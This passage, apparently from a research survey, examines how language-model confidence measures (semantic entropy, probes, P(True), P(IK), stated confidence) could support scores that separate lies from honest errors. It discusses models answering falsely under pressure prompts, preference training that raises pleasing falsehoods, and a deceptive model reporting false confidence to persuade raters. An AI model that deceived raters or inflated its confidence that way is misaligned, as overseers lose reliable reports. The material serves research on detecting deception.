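Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one meaning and rises as the probability spreads out. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, while grouping the first two gives 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. In the Australian example, grouping lowers the entropy only from 1.12 to 0.68. The maximum for two answers is 0.69, so the model's probability is split almost evenly between two different answers.

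Semantic entropy is fairly good at finding errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True), which comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. The paper also tested a version that uses only the share of sampled answers in each group, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy. This version did about as well and works for models whose developers don't publish token probabilities.

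The method can group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The method put the full dates and the years in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, though all the answers agreed.

For a deception score, the group probabilities are more useful than the entropy, which measures how scattered the answers are but not which answer the model favours. A researcher can ask a neutral question many times, take b as the share of answers that match the asserted claim, and take r as the share in the largest other group. The repeated questions in MASK are a coarse version of this. The number of samples limits the measure's precision. With ten samples, the estimate for a group whose true share is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16,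 so a difference of 0.1 means very little.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 also exaggerates the model's credence, though that may be fine for flagging errors. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected errors best at this setting. It squares each token's probability and rescales the results, so a one-token answer with probability 0.8 against a single rival at 0.2 comes up 94% of the time.

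Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data and cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. High entropy on a neutral query is good evidence that a later falsehood on the same question was a guess. Low entropy is harder to interpret, because it can occur whether the model knows the truth or has a settled misconception. The group shares help here, because b will be high if the model asserted its own misconception and low if it asserted something else.

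### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The third approach is to test whether the model scores correct answers above incorrect ones, rather than to find one probability for each claim. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, defines a model's knowledge of a fact, K, using all pairs of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer to a question. K is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If the correct answer scores higher in every pair, K = 1 and the model counts as knowing the fact fully.

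K depends on how the researcher scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as P(a | q), its length-normalized form or P(True). For an internal score, a probe uses the activity inside the network to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external one.

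These are the scores for the Volvo B58 question:

| Answer | Correct? | P(a \| q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

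Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probe ranks all eight correctly, although it gives the best answer only 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080. Full knowledge in this sense can therefore occur with low confidence. The string probability does badly partly because "Volvo Buses" is an unlikely wording, so ranking doesn't entirely remove the problem of competing phrasings.

The full study covered three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected one answer by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) and another 1,000 by sampling. A second language model graded these answers against the reference answer. If the tested model hadn't produced the reference answer, the researchers added it to the set. They trained the probe on separate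 questions.

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's, which was always P(True), but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also excluded questions where the model had written a correct answer in different words, the figure was 7.2%.

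If a model answers one of these questions wrongly, a score based on its outputs will show no sign that it favoured the correct answer, and the mistake will be classed as an honest error. A score based on the probe will show that the model ranked the correct answer first. Nothing in the study gave the models a reason to mislead anyone, so these wrong answers look much more like failures to retrieve a fact than decisions to conceal it.

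It is unclear how much of this knowledge is really hidden. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, most of what a probe could find was already in the output probabilities. The probe's advantage in AUROC shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. The lopsided cut-off they found can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking.

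A more serious problem is their finding that, when models wrote free answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text did as well as probes or better. A probe may therefore partly be learning what correct answers look like. Comparing answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* does, removes differences in difficulty between questions but not these cues in the text.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that appears hidden. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the text leading up to them. When they couldn't reason first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts reliably across different wordings and in both directions (at which club Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig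 at that club). With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Filler text in place of reasoning can help a model answer factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model answered 26.2% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% with reasoning switched off. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because the model recalled related facts before answering, although inventing facts at that stage made a wrong answer more likely.

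A neutral query should therefore allow the model as much reasoning as it had when it made its claim to the rater. If the model reasons only in the neutral query, it may retrieve a fact that it couldn't recall when answering the rater, and the score will count that failure of recall as a lie. If it reasons only when answering the rater, the neutral query may miss what it knew, and the score may count a lie as an honest error.

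### Confident errors about known facts

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) show that a model can give a false answer a high probability even when it knows the correct one. The researchers asked a model each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and counted it as knowing the answer if all six responses matched the reference answer. In *HACK*, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters met this standard on about 66% of questions from a trivia collection and about 32% of questions from real Google searches. Fewer than 6% of questions in either set had mixed results.

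The low temperature makes the test looser than it looks. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to the right one-token answer and 0.2 to a single rival would get all five samples right about 74% of the time, compared with 33% at temperature 1. Some of the "known" answers may therefore reflect fairly weak beliefs.

*HACK* independently checks the classification of questions as known or unknown by trying to correct the model's errors with steering. Steering adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity to push it from patterns typical of wrong answers towards those typical of right ones. It supplies no facts, so it should work mainly where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of errors on questions classified as known and 5–7% of errors on those classified as unknown. The difference supports the classification, although most errors on the supposedly known questions remained.

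The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. One prompt was written in the voice of a child with a school project, while others asked for accurate answers. The models now got 3–14% of these questions wrong. Even when the prompt told it to be truthful, Mistral wrongly changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the models were of these errors in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. By these cut-offs, the models were certain of between 10% and 40% of their errors on known questions in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and between 9% and 43% in *HACK*. Given the error rates for ordinary-looking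 prompts, a model makes these certain errors on somewhere between 0.3% and 5% of the questions it knows.

"Certain" covers a wide range of probabilities here. For the Mistral base model, it meant anything above about 0.5, and about 20% of the model's errors exceeded that cut-off. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The problem is probably worse in tuned models, where it matters most because these are the models that people use and raters judge.

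These rates may be somewhat too high, because some answers counted as errors are correct. In one of six examples that Simhi and colleagues print, a model names Molly Parker instead of June Lockhart as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, but Parker played the part in the 2018 remake. In another, the model calls the number of species in an area "species richness", which is a better answer than the reference, "biodiversity". *HACK* reports a manual check of 40 supposed errors that found only one the automatic matching had treated too strictly, but comparing an answer with the reference won't reveal that the reference is wrong or incomplete.

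Neither faulty references nor chance can explain all of the confident errors. In *HACK*, confident errors from one prompt recurred under another much more often than randomly chosen errors did. On the Google questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 26–41% for confident errors and 5–14% for random ones. Asking again with a similar prompt will therefore often produce the same mistake.

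Errors like these can get opposite grades depending on where the researcher measures b. Mistral's instruction-tuned model answered correctly and consistently that Scholastic published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. When the question came in the child's voice, it answered J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. If the researcher measures b on the plain question, b is close to 0 for Rowling, so 1 − b and r − b are both close to 1 and the answer looks like a flagrant lie. If the researcher measures b in the conversation where the model gave that answer, 1 − b is 0.01 and the answer looks entirely sincere.

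*HACK* calls such errors "dishonest", meaning that they don't match the model's internal knowledge. But a child asking for help with homework gives the model no reason to deceive, and the most likely explanation is that it answered a question about the author instead of the publisher. This is a mistake rather than a lie under the definition in MASK, which requires an intent to mislead.

MASK infers an intent to deceive from the pressure in its prompts, but a pressure prompt also changes the wording and setting of the question, which may be enough to cause an error. Putting the same known questions in a control prompt of similar length and style that gives the model no reason to mislead would help separate the two effects. If a model contradicts its neutral answer on 12% of questions under pressure and on 8% with the control prompt, only the difference of four percentage points is evidence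 of deception. A graded score needs the same correction, because a confident mistake about a known fact adds almost as much to the total as a deliberate lie.

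## Asking the model how sure it is

A token probability shows how likely a model is to write an answer, which depends on wording and habit as well as on whether the model has reason to think the answer is right. Researchers can also ask more directly by having the model judge whether a particular answer is correct, training it to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, or asking it to state how confident it is. These methods produce probabilities of different things, and not all of them can supply b and r, the credences in the asserted claim and its best rival.

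### P(True): judging a proposed answer

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when it is given a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. To test the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the prompt includes the question, "Proposed Answer: Sydney", and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The model's probability for "A" is its P(True) for Sydney. The method works for any claim, including one the model would hardly ever write. In the Volvo B58 example, Gemma 2 was very unlikely to write "Volvo Buses" but gave it a P(True) of 0.98.

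In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues first tried the True/False format on answers written by people, using the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question. Their largest base model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It was worse at judging its own answers. Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5, though on arithmetic it was above 0.5 for almost every answer, right or wrong.

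A model has trouble spotting its own mistakes because it found those answers plausible enough to write. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. The prompt also doesn't identify the proposed answer as the model's own, which could be useful in a deception test because a model that doesn't recognise a claim as its own has less reason to defend it.

Kadavath and colleagues found two ways to improve P(True). Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less to help the model rank right answers above wrong ones. They also showed the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them. In their example, the model judges the answer "James Monroe" to the question of who the third US president was, after seeing the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. Seeing the alternatives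 helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on programming and on mathematics problems with long solutions.

The extra samples also change what P(True) measures. If the prompt shows that one answer came up four times out of five, the model's judgment will probably depend partly on that agreement. A misconception that appears in every sample will then look well supported.

Results for P(True) on newer models vary widely. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared it with the token probability of the answer. On a medical exam, P(True) from a Mistral model was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.697. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, P(True) from the small model Qwen3-4B was close to chance at 0.535, while the token probability reached 0.744. But on open questions that require combining several facts, P(True) from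 the same Qwen model did better than the token probability, at 0.733 against 0.586. P(True) therefore needs checking on the model and kind of question at hand before using it to judge honesty.

Because P(True) is measured separately for each answer, the values for competing answers can add up to far more or less than one. Gemma 2's values for the six answers about the Volvo bus add up to about 4.1. Suppose the model had told a rater "BMW", which had a P(True) of b = 0.941. The highest-scoring alternative, "Volvo Buses", had r = 0.980, so 1 − b would be 0.059 and the margin r − b would be 0.039. The model gives the right answer a slightly higher value, but a researcher who looked only at b would conclude that it sincerely believed its false claim.

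### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's predicted probability that it will answer a question correctly, given before anyone proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce it. For each question they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1 and marked them right or wrong. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" into the training data and 10 copies labelled "I don't know". A prediction p then has a total penalty of

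−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 20/30. The labels are all yes or no, but together they teach the model to predict a fraction. The prediction isn't text. It comes from a small extra output attached to the network, which the researchers read at the last token of the question.

They trained one version on trivia questions alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, guessing the missing last word of a passage, and writing Python functions. Neither version trained on the mathematics word problems. These are the results for the largest model:

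| Test questions | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

AUROC measures how well P(IK) ranks questions the model usually gets right above the others. The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well without having trained on any, but its probabilities were too low. On the missing-word task, its probabilities were so consistently low that the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. The Brier scores for word problems are misleadingly good because the model got most of those problems wrong, so low predictions were nearly always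 close to the outcome.

P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on trivia that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on trivia that only B answered correctly. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did. Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

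P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. In cases like the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the training code had cut most of the passages too short to contain the answer, a low P(IK) on the shortened passages would be evidence that the model was guessing.

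A high P(IK) is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can also succeed by chance. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer (a product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked numbers at random should have a P(IK) of about 0.74, even if it didn't know what "composite" meant. Likewise, a P(IK) of 0.5 shows no knowledge on a yes-or-no question but a great deal on a question about someone's birthday, which is much harder to guess.

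The same example would produce the opposite error in semantic entropy. A model that understood the question perfectly might still give dozens of different correct answers, and their variety would be counted as uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues saw this problem in programming tasks, where larger models solved harder problems but often wrote a variety of correct programs. As the models grew, the entropy of their answers became a worse guide to what they knew.

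P(IK) also assumes that the model was trying to answer correctly when the researchers sampled its answers. If it had given wrong answers on purpose, the training would have taught it to predict failure, and P(IK) would be low for facts it knew.

### When a consistent mistake looks like knowledge

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from this sort of training. They trained ten fairly small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They measured accuracy as the probability the model assigned to the correct option when it answered without reasoning first. The test questions covered topics missing from the training data, such as ophthalmology for the medical questions.

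Before training, the researchers asked each model to write its percentage chance of being right. The correlation between these percentages and the models' accuracy was only 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two correlations aren't quite comparable, since the first uses written percentages and the second uses a probe on the network's internal activity. But the improvement appeared for every model and every set of questions.

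Yax and colleagues then compared the trained predictions with another quantity, output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is correct. For a question with M options it is

1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. H is then about 0.17, ln 4 is 1.39, and consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, accuracy is 0.97. If it is wrong, accuracy is 0.01, but consistency is still 0.88.

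On the academic and medical questions, the trained predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, it was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions, since the arithmetic ones closely resembled them and the medical ones covered different topics. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the models were tested on medical or academic questions. Across individual questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely the prediction tended to follow consistency.

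The order of learning supports this account. On the academic and medical data, the models first learned to predict their consistency, and this skill carried over to new topics. Later they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions, but that skill did not transfer. Yax and colleagues compare the second skill to what an outside observer could learn about where the model does well by watching it answer many questions. A model can assess its consistency on any question because consistency depends only on the model's own state.

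But as with low semantic entropy, that state can reflect a false belief as easily as a true one, since models also learn errors from their training text. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy on questions it almost always got right, but also on many it almost always got wrong. On the latter, it reliably chose the same wrong option and predicted that it would succeed. Its predictions never fell below chance (25%), although its accuracy on many questions did.

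This result means that a high P(IK) doesn't establish that a model knew the correct answer, or that its false answer was a lie. A model that firmly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia may have a P(IK) of 0.9, but it is making an honest error when it tells a rater "Sydney". A high P(IK) on an unfamiliar subject mostly shows that the model has a settled answer, which a researcher still has to compare with what the model asserted.

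On familiar subjects, the training labels indicate which of the model's answers were right, so an accurate prediction may rely on information the model didn't have when it answered.

### Confidence in numbers and phrases

Verbalized confidence is a confidence level that the model writes out as a number or phrase. It can be measured without token probabilities, which most companies don't provide. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested it on five tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude.

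Their simplest prompt asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0 to 1. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess with the highest probability. Another prompt had the model choose a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the researchers converted the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

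They compared these figures with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, which stood in for token probability, and with P(True), which they also estimated by sampling. These are the expected calibration errors for ChatGPT, where lower is better:

| Method | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
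| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than either alternative on all three sets of questions. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, and its calibration error on trivia fell from 0.078 to 0.024 with a single guess. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Claude 1's single stated number was worse calibrated than its sampled answers on the science questions, and the results for Llama 2 were mixed. The gain was also mostly in calibration, as ChatGPT's stated confidence was hardly better than its sampled answers at picking out which trivia answers to trust. The comparison used tuned models, and preference training tends to distort their token probabilities.

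Asking for several guesses helped most on the science questions, where it cut the error from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where researchers had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. When ChatGPT gave a single guess first and its confidence in a second reply, the error on trivia was 0.131, compared with 0.068 when it gave both in one reply. A deception test that asks for confidence after the model has made its claim may also get less accurate confidence ratings.

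Confidence phrases such as "likely" must be converted to numbers, and a model may not use them as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a check in which researchers give a model a number between 0 and 100, ask for a phrase that fits it, and then ask in a separate query what number the phrase stands for. If 85 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 70, the roundtrip error is 15. The error may arise because the model uses only a few phrases or because its two conversions disagree. In either case, an insincerity score based on phrases would include this error.

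### Stated distributions over answers

Wang and colleagues asked models for a full probability distribution over possible answers. For open questions, they prompted the model to reason step by step, propose fewer than five possible answers, and include "None of the above". The model gives each answer a confidence figure, and the figures must add up to 1. The answer with the highest figure counts as the model's final answer.

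They compared this format with a single stated confidence and with two guesses. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Model and questions | One confidence (AUROC / ECE) | Two guesses (AUROC / ECE) | Distribution (AUROC / ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.648 / 0.263 | 0.734 / 0.178 | 0.760 / 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 0.679 / 0.277 | 0.705 / 0.186 | 0.718 / 0.100 |
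| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.658 / 0.425 | 0.655 / 0.393 | 0.670 / 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions | 0.645 / 0.630 | 0.640 / 0.570 | 0.681 / 0.331 |

The distribution did best in every row. Most of the improvement was in calibration, and Qwen3-4B was still badly overconfident on open questions. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, gained less. Its average AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.778, and its ECE fell from 0.154 to 0.104.

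Part of the benefit seems to be arithmetic. Without the rule that the figures must add up to 1, a model's figures for two competing answers can total 110%. When Wang and colleagues dropped the rule, GPT-4.1's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When they then divided the figures by their total, the error fell to 0.109, lower than with the rule. But on open questions, doing the division afterwards reduced AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674. Lowering every number makes an overconfident model look better calibrated. Having the model divide the probability among the answers itself also seems to help its confidence separate good answers from bad ones.

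A "None of the above" option matters for open questions because the model can't list every possible answer. The option lets the model assign probability to all the listed answers being wrong, which lettered options usually don't allow. Removing the option raised Qwen3-4B's calibration error on those questions from 0.331 to 0.501.

On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B did worse when it gave a distribution over answers than when it stated a single confidence. Its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long calculation leads to one result, so the model has no natural set of rival answers to compare.

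For factual questions, a stated distribution suits a deception score because it gives b and r in a single reply. Suppose a neutral query about Australia's capital produces 0.70 for Canberra, 0.20 for Sydney and 0.10 for "None of the above". If the model told the rater "Sydney", b is 0.20, r is 0.70 and the margin is 0.50. If it told the rater "Melbourne", which isn't on the list, b is at most 0.10 and the margin is at least 0.60.

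### Bunching at high round numbers

When models are asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they mostly use only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to general knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42.1% of the questions, and was right on 85% of those.

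The habit persisted on scales that didn't end at 100. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71–83% of the models' answers, though they are only about 20% of the whole numbers in that range. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9–21% of the answers were well outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the answers stayed near the top instead of spreading out. Dai and Wang suggest that the models favour round numbers partly because these are common in their training text. If so, a written "95" partly reflects the model's estimate and partly how often people use that number when they write about confidence.

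Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model tested. The score, ideally 1, measures how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the confidence figures captured. With the shorter scale, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4 Maverick. This may be because the models were already using the longer scale in steps of roughly five points, which equal single steps on the shorter one.

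The bunched figures still help separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 across the six models. Smaller models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Probes on the same models' internal activity had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. The weak figures that Yax and colleagues got before training also came from small models, so they probably don't apply to the largest ones.

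When a model's stated confidences bunch together, a graded deception score can become a yes-or-no label. If a model states 95% confidence in all its neutral answers to yes-or-no questions, any answer it contradicts under pressure gets an insincerity score of 0.95, whether the belief was firm or weak.

A researcher with access to token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence more accurately, starts by computing a model's probability for each number it could write from 0 to 100. If a model gives 0.6 to "95", 0.3 to "80" and 0.1 to "50", it will usually write 95, but the probability-weighted average is 86. Using this average also partly answers Keeling and Street's objection that a written number is just one random draw.

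### What a stated number measures

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects something other than its token probabilities. In Gemma 3 27B, six measures of the answer's token probabilities together accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the network's internal activity just after the answer accounted for 38%.

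The model seems to form this judgment before it reaches the position where it states its confidence, and then to retrieve it there. Kumaran and colleagues copied the internal activity at the line break after an answer the model was unsure of to the line break after an answer it was sure of. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. When they blocked the model's direct access to the question and answer as it stated its confidence, its reports changed no more often than in a control test.

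The model's stated confidence was no better than its average token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. But the two measures contain different information, which matters for detecting lies. A model that writes a false answer under pressure will often give it a high token probability, because the pressure made that answer likely. The model could still judge the answer to be wrong when asked about it afterwards. It is unclear whether it does, and the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a reason for doubt.

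### Access, cost and meaning

The methods differ in how much access and work they require, and in what their numbers mean:

| Measure | Access needed | Cost | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or many repeated replies | One short query per answer, plus any extra samples | This proposed answer is correct |
| P(IK) | The model's weights and a set of marked questions | Many sampled answers per training question, then a training run; cheap afterwards | The model's next answer will be correct, whatever it is |
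| One stated number | Text only | A few extra tokens | The answer just given is correct |
| Stated distribution | Text only | A longer reply, usually with reasoning | Each listed answer is correct, or none of them is |

The last column describes what the prompt or training is meant to produce, and the numbers often fall short of it. A reply that gives a distribution takes more computation than one that gives a single number, but it can save computation when a researcher wants many samples. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues matched the strongest competing method's best Brier score with about a sixth of the computation.

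For an insincerity score, P(True) and stated distributions are the most useful because they attach a probability to a particular claim. A stated distribution is probably the better starting point for a closed model, since it includes rival answers and divides one total among them. P(True) is useful for checking a claim that the model left out of its distribution. P(IK) can't supply b or r because it doesn't refer to any particular answer. It can help exclude questions the model had little chance of getting right, much as MASK excludes cases with no consistent belief, but it doesn't require the model to give the same answer every time.

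Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the trends they found in honest self-evaluation might not hold for a model that had learned to deceive. P(True) and stated confidence are especially vulnerable to deception, because calling a false claim true and reporting high confidence in it would help such a model persuade a rater to accept the claim.

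## How preference training distorts confidence

A model's answer probabilities describe what it is likely to write, and preference training is designed to change that. If the training rewards an answer for any reason other than its truth, that answer's probability rises and becomes a worse guide to what the model knows.

### From rewards to probabilities

Without any restraint, a model in reinforcement learning can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a single question, training then tries to maximize

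Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

Here y is a possible answer, and both sums run over all possible answers. π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gives to y, and π(y) is the probability after training. r(y) is the reward for y and is unrelated to the plain r that stands for the best rival's credence. The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In practice the starting model has usually had some instruction tuning, but the example below uses a base model for simplicity.

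At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This holds only if r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] has the same value for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that we still have to divide by a constant to make the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Truth matters only as far as the reward depends on it.

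As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the base model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and a pleasing falsehood 0.1. The reward model scores the falsehood 2 points higher, and β is 0.5. The falsehood's probability grows by a factor of exp(2/0.5) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6 relative to the truth's. The two weights are 0.9 and 5.46, and dividing each by their total gives 0.14 for the truth and 0.86 for the falsehood. The result depends heavily on β:

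| β | Truth | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

At β = 0.5, the token probabilities reflect which answer is rewarded. A researcher who took the falsehood's probability of 0.86 as the model's credence in it would give it an insincerity score of 0.14 and class it as an honest error. The trained model would then appear not to know a truth that the base model knew.

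The harm to a deception score depends on how far the change spreads. The reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so training may favor the falsehood only when a customer seems to want reassurance. The model may then still give the truth a probability of 0.9 on a neutral query, and the falsehood it tells the customer will get an insincerity score of 0.9. If the habit carries over to plain questions, the neutral query is distorted too and can't reveal the lie. In principle, dividing by the same factors would recover the original 0.9 and 0.1, but a researcher seldom knows the rewards, and real training doesn't reach the exact maximum.

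The formula can also inflate confidence in true answers. If the base model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the false one 0.4, and the reward model scores the true answer higher by the same 2 points, the true answer ends up at 0.99. That probability no longer reflects the base model's uncertainty.

### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of a base model with the version produced by all later training. On part of MMLU, a broad academic exam, it compared the probability each version gave to each lettered option with how often that option was right. The base model was "highly calibrated", while the later version was significantly worse calibrated.

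The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams, so the later training doesn't seem to have removed much knowledge. RLHF also greatly improved the model's score on a test of common misconceptions, where the wrong answers are familiar sayings and popular beliefs. This fits the formula, since true answers become more probable when raters reward them. The same training can therefore make a model's answers more truthful and its probabilities less informative.

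OpenAI's comparison covered one model and treated all the later training as a single step. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, which divides a conversation into user and assistant turns, they ran each tuned model on MMLU twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once in the chat format.

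| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
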